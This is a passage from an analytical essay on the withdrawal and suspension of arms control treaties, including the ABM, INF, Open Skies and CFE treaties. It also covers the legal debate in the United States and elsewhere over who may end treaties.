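Putin said the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not threaten Russia, which he said had long had an effective system for overcoming missile defences. Boese reports that when the withdrawal took effect, Russia's foreign minister called it "a fait accompli" and its defence minister described the American defences as "virtual". Russia also wanted good relations with the United States and a new treaty on warheads, and it had signed one, the Moscow Treaty, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect.

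On 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The two countries had signed START II in 1993 to cut long-range nuclear weapons further and ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia's April 2000 law ratifying START II had already named a US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave.

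START II had never entered into force, partly because Russia's ratification also depended on the 1997 agreements that the United States had not ratified. Russia therefore had no treaty in force to withdraw from and gave up only a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect. Boese calls the move largely symbolic, since the Moscow Treaty had in effect replaced START II. But the Moscow Treaty let each side choose which weapons to cut, so Russia could now keep the heavy multiple-warhead missiles that START II would have abolished. American negotiators had long wanted to eliminate those missiles because a few of them could destroy many silos in a first strike.

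### What the United States built

The first interceptor went into its silo at Fort Greely in July 2004, 31 months after the withdrawal notice. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number that the ABM Treaty allowed at one site. The obstacle had therefore been the treaty's ban on defending the whole country, not its limit on the number of interceptors.

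The results have been modest for the money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a critic of the programme, cites a government auditors' estimate that missile defence received about $142 billion after the exit, including $67 billion for this system. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) counts 11 successes in 19 intercept tests and argues that physics and engineering, rather than the treaty, had held missile defence back. Senator Jack Reed made a similar point on the day of the exit, when he called the technologies that would have broken the treaty "mere concepts that are years away".

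Defenders of the withdrawal can answer that the threat described in the notice did emerge, since North Korea tested missiles able to reach North America in 2017. A defence that works some of the time is more useful against three missiles than against 300. The ABM Treaty would also have forbidden a November 2020 test in which a US Navy ship shot down a target representing a long-range missile, because the interceptor was based at sea.

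A state's stated reason for leaving a treaty does not limit what it builds afterward. Bush justified leaving the ABM Treaty by citing the threat from terrorists and small hostile states, and for two decades American policy was to defend the homeland only against attacks of that size. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield, later named Golden Dome, that is also meant to stop attacks by major powers and includes interceptors in space. The United States did not have to give new notice, because its 2002 withdrawal had ended the whole treaty.

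### Did the exit cause Russia's new weapons?

In March 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament, including Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He presented them as Russia's answer to American missile defence, and claimed that Russia had worked intensively on new arms since the United States left the ABM Treaty, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. Carnegie India (2026) traces the connection to 2001, when Putin warned that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons that do not fly on a ballistic path. Putin says Russia successfully tested Burevestnik and Poseidon in late October 2025.

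The design of the weapons is consistent with this explanation. Interceptors like the American ones are designed to hit warheads on a predictable path through space, and all three weapons avoid such a path. Chatham House adds that Avangard grew out of Albatross, a Soviet research project that Russia revived after the American withdrawal.

The same history is also evidence against attributing these weapons simply to the US withdrawal. Soviet engineers started Albatross while the ABM Treaty was in force, so the treaty had not removed Moscow's interest in such weapons. In December 2001 Putin also claimed that Russia could already defeat missile defences. The United States built a defence of 44 interceptors, which could have stopped at most a small fraction of Russia's roughly 1,500 deployed long-range warheads, so Russia did not need exotic weapons to get through it.

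Russian planners, however, had to consider what the American system could become over several decades, and without the treaty they had no agreed limits to rely on. The exit most likely strengthened the case inside Russia for weapons that some of its engineers already wanted to build, and gave Putin a justification for them abroad. It is impossible to tell how many Russia would have built anyway. The Carnegie Endowment blames American missile defences for arms races with Russia and China, but China never belonged to the treaty and has many other reasons to enlarge its small arsenal.

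### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles fired from ships or aircraft. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. Inspectors checked the destruction and visited former missile sites, but their right to do so ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty entered into force.

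The United States first concluded in 2014 that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Washington later identified the weapon as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, described how he believed Russia had hidden its tests. The treaty allowed a state to fire a cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile ground launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test might look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

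Russia admitted that the missile existed but put its maximum range at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés what it presented as the missile's launch canister, but American officials stayed away because a static display cannot show how far a missile flies. Moscow also claimed that the launchers at the American missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and so broke the treaty.

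The United States never published the flight data behind its charge, so outsiders had to rely on governments. The Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed the American finding, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the finding on 4 December 2018. Reports from Ukraine have since strengthened the case. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which, if correct, means that Russia's stated range was false.

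### Suspension, notice and the first test

In October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, before his government had followed any withdrawal procedure. The American strategy in 2017 had been to press Russia to comply, and the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* says that Trump "abruptly shifted tactics". He cited both Russia's violation and China, which the treaty left free to build the missiles that the United States had given up. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply.

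When the 60 days ran out, the United States suspended its own obligations with immediate effect, relying on Russia's breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interests clause. The two steps had different legal grounds but rested on the same facts. According to ASIL, Pompeo based the withdrawal on Article XV and the accusation of breach on the treaty's ban on producing, possessing or testing such missiles. On the day the withdrawal took effect, he linked the two in a statement quoted by VOA, arguing that the new missile was a direct threat and "jeopardizes U.S. supreme interests".

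If the United States had ended the treaty for breach under general treaty law, Russia could have denied the breach, and the treaty's legal status would have depended on who was right. Using Article XV avoided this problem because the United States needed only to decide to withdraw and wait out the notice period.

The suspension removed much of the notice period's protection. In March 2019 the Pentagon announced it would start making components for test missiles, which it acknowledged would have been inconsistent with the treaty before 2 February. It also asked Congress for nearly $100 million to develop three systems beyond the treaty's range limits, according to the Arms Control Association. Putin had immediately suspended Russia's obligations too, so for the last six months neither side was observing a treaty that was formally still in force. If American intelligence was correct, Russia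 lost little, because it had already fielded the 9M729 in several battalions.

The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty took effect on 2 August 2019. The Russian Foreign Ministry called it "a grave mistake" and accused the United States of using misleading information to create the crisis (*Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States*, The Pioneer, 2019). The ministry also confirmed that the treaty had ended, at the initiative of the United States (*Pompeo says US quits INF Treaty*, TASS, 2019).

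On 18 August, sixteen days after withdrawing from the INF Treaty, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an island off California. NDTV's *Inf Missile Treaty*, a collection of news agency reports, describes it as the first American test of a missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres since the withdrawal. The test could take place so soon because the missile was a version of the Tomahawk, which the navy had used for decades, and the launcher was of the same family as those in Romania. Moscow took this as proof of its complaint about the Romanian site, while the Pentagon replied that the two launchers were configured differently. The test showed that adapting a naval missile for ground launch was a small step, and a notice period matters less when the steps needed are small.

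### The moratorium that ended in a statement

After the INF Treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges in any region where the United States had not deployed its own, and invited NATO to do the same. Putin sent the proposal to other governments in September 2019. In October 2020 he also offered not to station the 9M729 in European Russia and to allow mutual inspections of Russian missiles in Kaliningrad and the American sites in Romania and Poland.

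NATO rejected the moratorium as not credible, because Russia had already deployed the missile. Accepting it would have left Russia with the weapon and NATO without one. The 2020 offer dealt with part of that objection, but Russia could have kept the missiles east of the Urals and driven or flown them back within days.

The day after the United States left the INF Treaty, the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to deploy American missiles in Asia quickly to counter China, according to the same news agency reports. The first deployment came only in April 2024, when the US Army brought a Tomahawk launcher to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there afterwards. That July, Washington and Berlin announced plans for deployments in Germany. In November 2024, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile of a range the treaty had banned.

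On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium on deploying INF-range missiles. It said the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. Russia did not have to give notice, because the moratorium was a unilateral promise with no exit terms. The moratorium had outlived the INF Treaty by six years, although NATO members thought Russia had been breaking it from the start.

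### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty let its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's whole territory and take photographs. President Eisenhower had proposed the idea to the Soviet Union in 1955, but the treaty was not signed until 1992 and entered into force in 2002. A party had to announce a flight 72 hours ahead, officials of the observed country travelled on board, and the cameras had a resolution of no better than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any party could buy copies of the pictures from any flight. By 2020 the parties had flown more than 1,500 missions, including nearly 200 American flights over Russia and about 70 Russian flights over the United States.

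Most American complaints about Open Skies concerned Russian limits on observation flights. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It refused flights within ten kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it treats as independent states, and in September 2019 it denied a flight over a large military exercise. It had also designated an airfield in occupied Crimea for refuelling, which the United States saw as an attempt to gain recognition of the annexation. Pompeo further accused Russia of using the flights to collect targeting information on American and European infrastructure.

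Russia justified its Kaliningrad limit by citing a Polish flight in 2014 that had disrupted civil aviation over a small area, and it applied a treaty rule on borders to the Georgian regions because it regarded them as foreign territory. The targeting charge was also weaker than it sounded, because companies sell satellite images about as sharp as those the treaty allowed. But Russia's refusals over Kaliningrad and the exercise did undermine the purpose of a treaty that promised access to each party's whole territory.

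The United States had already retaliated in kind. From 2018 it limited Russian flights over Hawaii and stopped providing overnight facilities for Russian crews at some bases. Withdrawal went much further than these measures. The administration also withdrew without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a 2019 law required, on the Justice Department's advice that the requirement was unconstitutional.

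The Open Skies Treaty has no supreme-interests clause, so a party may leave for any reason, or none, on six months' notice. The depositaries, Canada and Hungary, must call a conference of the parties between 30 and 60 days after a notice to consider the withdrawal's effects. They held the conference on the US withdrawal by video on 6 July 2020. It could discuss how the treaty would work without the United States, but had no power to judge or delay the exit.

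On the day Washington gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, ten European governments, including France and Germany, expressed regret. They shared its concerns about Russian conduct but intended to continue the flights. Several had no photographic satellites, and the flights gave them pictures they could discuss openly. The treaty gave its smaller parties a right to the photographs, whereas American officials could choose whether to share satellite images.

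### Russia follows the United States out

Once the United States had left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, while NATO members could still fly over Russia. Moscow therefore asked the remaining parties for written guarantees that they would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington or close their territory to flights over American bases in Europe.

The other parties replied that they would keep to the treaty, whose rules already limited the data to members and gave Russia the right to fly over their whole territory. Russia found this insufficient, and it had reason to worry, because NATO members routinely share intelligence and no outsider could tell if a photograph had been copied. But a written promise would have been just as hard to check, so it is unclear how much protection Russia expected from one.

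On 15 January 2021 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that it was starting domestic procedures to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty. Joe Biden, who had criticised Trump's exit, became president five days later, and the timing suggests that Moscow was partly testing whether he would rejoin. In late May his administration told Russia that the United States would not. By then the US Air Force was already retiring the two aircraft it had used for treaty flights. Russia gave notice on 18 June, and its exit took effect on 18 December 2021, nearly ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

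The Open Skies Treaty still operates among its remaining parties, but they have lost the flights over Russia, the reason most of them joined. Satellites showed the Russian build-up around Ukraine in detail, so the flights would probably have added little warning. But they would have provided evidence collected jointly with Russian officers on board, which a government finds harder to dismiss than another country's satellite photographs.

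### The case for leaving and the case against

The case for withdrawal is strongest for the INF Treaty. *Holding Russia Accountable* (2019), from Senator Mike Lee's office, called the exit the right decision and long overdue after years of Russian violations. A ban that only one side observes gives the violator a military advantage, and years of American complaints had not persuaded Russia to destroy a single missile. If the United States had stayed, other states would also have concluded that they could break an arms control treaty without consequences.

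Kimball (2019), in *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director*, agrees that Russia's violation was unacceptable and deserved a strong response, but objects that withdrawal did not remove the 9M729s and left nothing in the treaty's place. Bugos (2019), in *Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal*, adds that New START was then the only treaty still limiting the two countries' nuclear deployments. Withdrawing in response to a breach also frees the violator, which no longer has to hide its missiles or limit their number. The United States gained the right to deploy similar missiles, but Russia's were in Europe and the first American deployment was in the Philippines. The exit therefore achieved little as a response to Russia. It makes more sense as a response to China, which was not a party to the treaty and so had not violated it.

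The withdrawal from Open Skies is harder to defend. Russia had violated parts of the treaty, but the United States was still flying over Russia more often than Russia flew over the United States, and its allies wanted to continue. The withdrawal from the ABM Treaty rests on a different argument, that a treaty can become unsuitable even when both sides comply with it. The supreme-interests clause was written for roughly this situation, although a party that can amend a treaty has less need to leave it.

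Critics also warn that one withdrawal can lead to others. Russia's renunciation of START II and its departure from Open Skies both fit this pattern, though in each case Russia had set conditions beforehand that the United States or its allies did not meet. The INF exit ended no other treaty. Their other common warning, about lost verification, applies mainly to Open Skies, because the ABM Treaty never had inspections and those under the INF Treaty had stopped in 2001. The INF exit did remove the standard by which governments could judge the 9M729 missile illegal.

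The INF and Open Skies notices also served as ultimatums. Washington offered to stay in the INF Treaty if Russia destroyed its missile, and Pompeo offered to reconsider the Open Skies exit if Russia returned to full compliance. Neither offer worked. Threatening to leave a treaty puts pressure on a government that values it, but it was doubtful that Russia valued the INF Treaty. Putin had complained since 2007 that the treaty bound Russia while several neighbouring countries freely built the missiles it banned. The American exit freed Russia to build them without the diplomatic damage of leaving first.

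## Who may decide to withdraw under domestic law

The US Constitution lets a president make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep the country out. The comprehensive test ban won only 48 votes in 1999, and the United States has never ratified it. The Constitution contains no rule on leaving treaties, and presidents have claimed that power for themselves. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it without a vote in Congress, as President Trump did from the INF and Open Skies treaties.

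### Two lawsuits without an answer

In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end its defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and a district court ruled that Congress had to take part. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling. *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001), a Justice Department memorandum, lists the appeals court's eight reasons. The strongest is that if withdrawal also required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, 34 senators could keep the country in a treaty that the president and the other 66 wanted to end.

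The Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of *Goldwater v. Carter* on 13 December 1979, 19 days before the defence treaty with Taiwan ended. Six of the nine justices supported dismissal. Four, led by William Rehnquist, considered the dispute a political question, meaning one that the elected branches must settle. Lewis Powell thought that courts could decide such a case, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president. The Senate had voted for wording that claimed a role in ending defence treaties, but it never took a final vote on the resolution. Thurgood Marshall, the sixth, gave no reasons. Only William Brennan ruled on whether Carter could end the treaty, and he sided with Carter because he thought that ending it followed from the president's power to recognise foreign governments.

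Congress was just as passive when Bush left the ABM Treaty, which drew "just a few congressional objections", according to the legal publication Lawfare. Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other House members sued, but a district judge dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* in December 2002, six months after the treaty had ended. He ruled that treaty termination is a political question that the courts cannot resolve, a position only four justices had taken in 1979. He also held that individual members could not sue over an injury to Congress as a whole.

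### The Justice Department's case for the president

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, has developed the argument for presidential power in most detail. John Yoo and Robert Delahunty wrote their ABM memorandum there on 15 November 2001, four weeks before Bush announced the withdrawal. The White House had asked whether the president could suspend parts of the treaty to allow missile-defence tests, and they answered that he could suspend or terminate it on his own.

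The argument for a presidential power to end treaties starts from a difference in wording. The Constitution gives Congress only the legislative powers "herein granted", but it gives the president "the executive Power" without that qualification. The British crown's executive power had included both making and ending treaties. The framers gave the Senate a share in making them and did not mention ending them, so on this reading the whole power to end them went to the president. The argument extends this to suspending a treaty, since suspension is a smaller step.

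Treaties are also part of the "supreme law of the land", like statutes, which no president can repeal alone. Yoo and Delahunty reply that this clause sets the rank of treaties and does not cover how to end them, and that the president decides at every stage whether a treaty comes into being. But a president can also veto a bill, and that does not let him repeal a statute. Yoo and Delahunty concede that scholars disagree about termination. Taheran (2023), in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, adds that early presidents generally sought congressional approval to end treaties and that acting alone became normal only gradually. This history weakens the claim that the Constitution's text plainly gave the president sole power to end treaties.

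Yoo and Delahunty also infer from *Goldwater* that no court could review a president's withdrawal from a treaty. Powell's opinion suggests otherwise, because he would have heard the case if Congress had acted.

Congress did act on Open Skies, passing a 2019 law that required the secretaries of state and defence to tell it, at least 120 days before the United States gave notice, that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the other parties. The secretaries made both statements on 22 May 2020 but refused to wait. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argued that giving notice is an act of diplomacy, which belongs to the president alone, and that the law would have stretched a six-month exit to ten months. Klehm's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations* (2020) reported that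 the office released the opinion only in December 2020, after the exit had taken effect, together with a 2018 opinion that the president could leave the North American trade agreement.

The 2020 opinion relies heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace. The Court held that only the president may recognise foreign states, partly because Congress has no similar power. That reasoning applies poorly to treaties, because the Constitution gives the Senate a share in making them. Taheran points out that the Court warned in the same judgment that the executive "is not free from the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" in foreign affairs.

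The Office of Legal Counsel also cites the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law. But according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the *Restatement* supports unilateral withdrawal where international law permits it and neither the Senate's consent resolution nor a statute limits it. The 120-day law was such a limit, so the office's position went further than the *Restatement*'s.

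### The 2023 law on leaving NATO

Congress imposed a much stricter limit in December 2023. Its annual defence law bars the president from suspending, denouncing or leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's 1949 founding agreement, unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The law also bars spending on an unauthorised exit, as a 2019 law had done. Marco Rubio, then a senator, sponsored the measure with the Democrat Tim Kaine. In 2025 Rubio became secretary of state, the official who would normally send a notice of withdrawal.

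The North Atlantic Treaty itself would be easy for the United States to leave. Since 1969, any member has been able to withdraw on one year's notice without giving a reason. Members send their notice to the US government as depositary, so the United States would send its notice to its own government.

Whether the statute binds a president depends on whether the power to withdraw is exclusively his. In a 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when a president defies Congress, and that he can then prevail only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks Congress can legislate against unilateral exits, according to the Reuters report *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (Volcovici,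 2026). In 2019, he and Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, argued that such a law would make a president's authority to withdraw much less certain and courts more likely to rule on the merits.

If the Office of Legal Counsel is right that Congress cannot impose a 120-day wait, it surely cannot require a two-thirds vote. But the office's opinion accepts that laws made under Congress's powers over war, trade or foreign aid may affect diplomacy, and finds that the Open Skies law used none of these powers. Congress could answer that an alliance committing American forces is much closer to its powers to declare war and to raise and fund an army. The statute requiring the vote also removes Powell's objection, because Congress has now taken a formal position. The plaintiff would still need a right to sue, and a whole chamber would have a better claim than a group of members.

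The statute restricts only formal withdrawal, so it cannot make a president defend an ally. The treaty requires each member to take the action "it deems necessary" after an attack, and a president who wanted to abandon the alliance could withdraw troops and announce that he would do nothing.

### Sixty-six withdrawals in one memorandum

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, 31 of them linked to the UN, according to the Vermont Journal of Environmental Law's *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026). They included the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change, which the Senate had approved without opposition. Trump's memorandum defined "withdrawal" from UN entities as ceasing participation or funding, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes. Neither step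 ends a treaty for a state. The United Nations (2026), as depositary, recorded a formal withdrawal from the climate convention on 27 February 2026, to take effect a year later, so in December 2026 the United States is still a party.

Volcovici reported in January that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, was considering a lawsuit and argued that the United States must leave a treaty by the process it used to join. The law professor Harold Koh has defended a version of this idea, the "mirror principle", under which leaving requires the same degree of legislative approval as entering. The withdrawal from the climate treaty also came up in a separate case, in which the Justice Department was already suing to strike down New York's law charging energy companies for their emissions. New York argued that the withdrawal undercut the department's claim that the law conflicted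 with American climate diplomacy, and the department replied that the withdrawal strengthened that claim, according to E&E News' *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law*.

Lawyers also disagree about how a later president could rejoin. If the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate treaty survives the withdrawal, a president could rejoin alone, as Just Security's contributors argue. If the withdrawal cancelled that consent, rejoining would need a new two-thirds vote, which 34 senators could block. No court has decided the point, and Michael Gerrard of Columbia University says in E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty* that judges might avoid it again. Old consent could help only where a treaty still exists. After the United States left the ABM and INF treaties, a president who wanted to return would have had to negotiate a new treaty with Russia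 and win 67 Senate votes for it.

### Britain, South Africa and Russia

British ministers can make and leave treaties without a vote in Parliament under the royal prerogative, the crown's remaining powers, but they cannot use it to change domestic law. In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to three that ministers needed an act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the European Union, because leaving would remove rights that EU law provided in Britain under a 1972 act. A short act became law on 16 March, 51 days after the judgment.

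The *Miller* ruling would rarely stop ministers from withdrawing Britain from an arms control treaty without Parliament's approval, since such treaties mostly bind governments and give citizens few rights. Using or possessing landmines is a crime in Britain, but ministers could leave the landmine convention without changing that law, which would remain in force until Parliament repealed it.

South Africa's rule is broader. In October 2016, without asking parliament, its government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide and other grave crimes. The opposition Democratic Alliance sued, and on 22 February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that parliament must approve a withdrawal first. The court reasoned that the constitution requires parliament's approval before such a treaty can bind the country, and that a notice of withdrawal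 is the counterpart of ratification. It declared the notice invalid and ordered the government to revoke it, which it did in March. The same reasoning would apply to a disarmament treaty.

Russia requires a federal law to denounce a treaty that parliament has ratified. On 10 May 2023, Putin submitted a bill to leave the CFE Treaty. Both houses approved it within two weeks, and he signed it on 29 May. The requirement does not restrain Putin, because parliament does not refuse him on matters of this kind.

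### Is an exit that breaks domestic law still valid?

Other governments normally look only at who signed the notice, and the Vienna Convention does not require a president or foreign minister to prove further authority. Taheran concludes that international law neither requires Congress's approval nor prevents Congress from demanding it. A president who gave notice of withdrawal from NATO in defiance of the 2023 law would therefore probably end American membership a year later, even if the withdrawal was illegal under American law.

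The best contrary argument relies on Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state invalidate its consent to a treaty if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. The article does not mention withdrawal, but the international lawyer Hannah Woolaver argued in 2019 that a similar rule should cover it. Under such a rule, other NATO members could cite the published statute and treat the notice as void. They would hesitate, because they would be siding with an American law against the American president, and could not make him honour the alliance anyway.

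A South African court ruled on the government's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court while the government could still revoke it. The judgment came 18 weeks after the notice, within the one-year notice period set by the Rome Statute. The NPT's three-month notice period would already have ended by then. The length of a treaty's notice period therefore helps determine whether a domestic court can stop a withdrawal in time.

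### Would a vote make treaties last longer?

The effect of requiring legislative approval depends on the size of the majority. When Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties, his party held 53 Senate seats and the Democrats controlled the House. If legislators had voted on party lines, a simple majority of the Senate would have approved both exits, while a two-thirds rule or a requirement that both houses approve would have blocked them.

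Parliaments are often no more reluctant than governments to leave a treaty. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave the landmine convention, and Latvia's voted 66 to 14. In Iran, many lawmakers want to leave the NPT, while the country's leaders hold back. Requiring a parliamentary vote is likely to stop only exits that divide the country, such as those a new president makes to undo a predecessor's policy. Other parties are also least able to foresee these exits when they sign.

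If Congress forces a president to stay in a treaty, the president can still stop complying with it. Just Security notes that the United States attended none of the main climate meetings in 2025 and failed to submit a mandatory emissions report while still a party. In arms control, a president can also avoid a vote by suspending a treaty, and Trump suspended the INF Treaty on the day he gave notice of withdrawal. A rule on withdrawal alone would therefore protect little, which is presumably why the NATO law also covers suspension. Strict exit rules could also make senators more cautious about consenting to treaties, or lead presidents to use executive agreements, which need no Senate vote.

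Involving the legislature delays withdrawal only modestly. Britain needed seven weeks to pass its act, and Ukraine's parliament took days to approve the suspension of the landmine convention. The Open Skies law would have added four months because Congress put its waiting period before the notice. A legislature could instead vote during the notice period, when the government could still revoke the notice if it lost the vote. Withdrawal would then take no longer than it does now, though the other parties would already have begun preparing for it.

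## Russia's suspensions and its revoked test-ban ratification

Russia needs an act of parliament to leave a treaty that parliament has ratified, but in urgent cases the president can suspend one by decree. He must then send parliament a bill, and the treaty resumes if the lower house rejects the bill (Hollis 2007, *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*).

Governments also have reasons unrelated to domestic law to suspend a treaty instead of leaving it. A state that withdraws must wait out a notice period, during which it still owes inspections, while a state that suspends may claim to be free of its obligations the same day. The suspending state can offer to resume in return for concessions. It can also accuse the other side of breaking the treaty first and, since it has not left, try to blame that side if the treaty fails.

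Under Article 57 of the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend a treaty if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent. Otherwise it needs one of the general grounds, such as a material breach or changed circumstances, which Ukraine invoked to suspend the landmine convention. During a suspension, Article 72 frees the states concerned from performing the treaty towards each other but forbids acts that would obstruct its resumption. The CFE Treaty and New START each have a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, so Russia had to find a legal basis elsewhere.

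### The CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings on five kinds of heavy weapon in Europe for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. After the Warsaw Pact dissolved and some of its members joined NATO, the parties signed an agreement in Istanbul in 1999 to replace the two blocs' ceilings with national ones. Russia ratified it, but NATO's members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised to do at the same meeting.

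In April 2007 President Putin announced a "moratorium" on the treaty. This was legally impossible, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*, and in July he signed a decree suspending it instead. Russia gave 150 days' notice, the period the treaty sets for withdrawal, and listed six circumstances that it said affected its security, including American forces in Bulgaria and Romania. It said it would resume participation only if NATO accepted lower ceilings, the Baltic states returned to negotiations, and the 1999 agreement took effect by July 2008.

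Russia set out its legal argument only in July 2008, in a note to the Netherlands, the treaty's depositary. In the note, which is in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia argued that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend on the same grounds and by the same procedure, because the greater power includes the lesser.

Hollis had considered this argument a year earlier and found the law uncertain. In its favour, suspension does less damage to a treaty than withdrawal, because a suspended treaty can simply resume, while a state that has left must consent to be bound again. But the Vienna Convention provides for withdrawal and suspension in separate articles and never treats them as interchangeable.

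Several parties rejected Russia's suspension. The United States replied that the treaty did not permit it and that Russia's obligations "continue in force", while Britain and Türkiye reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach. It is not clear that suspension was a less serious step for these governments than withdrawal. A Russian withdrawal would have forced them to decide whether to keep their own ceilings. After the suspension, they remained bound to one another, and for nearly four years they kept offering Russia data and inspections although Russia had stopped doing the same for them.

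In November 2011 the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and others stopped sending Russia data and notifications and stopped accepting its inspections. They still observed the ceilings on tanks and other weapons, which, unlike data sharing, a government cannot suspend for one country alone.

Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015, citing NATO's expansion. On 9 June 2023 it gave notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause, and the exit took effect on 7 November. It again complained about NATO's enlargement and the unratified 1999 agreement, and called Finland's entry into NATO "the last straw". The exit made little practical difference because Russia had already suspended its participation for almost sixteen years. A senior American official said that it would "change nothing on the ground", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally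 Withdraws From CFE Treaty*.

### NATO's members suspend the treaty too

On the day Russia's exit took effect, NATO's members announced that they would suspend the CFE Treaty for as long as necessary. The Dutch Treaty Database now records suspensions by 26 of the 29 remaining parties, most recently by Kazakhstan in December 2025. It lists none for Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine.

Many of these governments relied on changed circumstances. The United States argued that nobody in 1990 had foreseen one party invading another, and that no state would have accepted the ceilings if Russia were free of them. The argument about Russia's departure is weak, because parties that agree to a withdrawal clause foresee that members may leave, and Washington conceded that Russia had used a right the treaty gave it. Russia's departure also left US obligations under the ceilings unchanged. The invasion of Ukraine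 is a better ground. The preamble lists preventing military conflict in Europe among the treaty's aims, so peace among the parties was plausibly an essential basis of their consent.

NATO's members could have avoided these difficulties by withdrawing on 150 days' notice. France, Iceland, Italy and the United States said they chose suspension so that the treaty could resume if conditions improved. Several allies could hardly argue that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend, because they had rejected that argument in 2007. Germany came close to making it when it cited harm to its "supreme interests" and waited 150 days.

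Notice periods varied widely. Bulgaria's suspension took effect almost at once, Britain gave 30 days' notice and Norway 90. Poland notified the depositary twelve days after its suspension began. There is no recorded objection to any of the NATO suspensions, though Russia, the state most likely to complain, was no longer a party.

### The plutonium agreement

In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed that each would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, together enough for about 17,000 warheads. They later settled on turning it into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant ran far over budget, and Washington proposed to dilute its plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that it had not agreed to the change and that diluted plutonium could be recovered.

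Putin suspended the plutonium agreement by decree on 3 October 2016, citing changed circumstances and unfriendly American acts. As conditions for resuming it, Russia demanded that the United States reduce its forces in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000, lift its sanctions, and compensate Russia for the damage they had done, including the cost of Russia's own counter-sanctions. Washington was unlikely to accept these terms, so they look more like a list of grievances than an offer.

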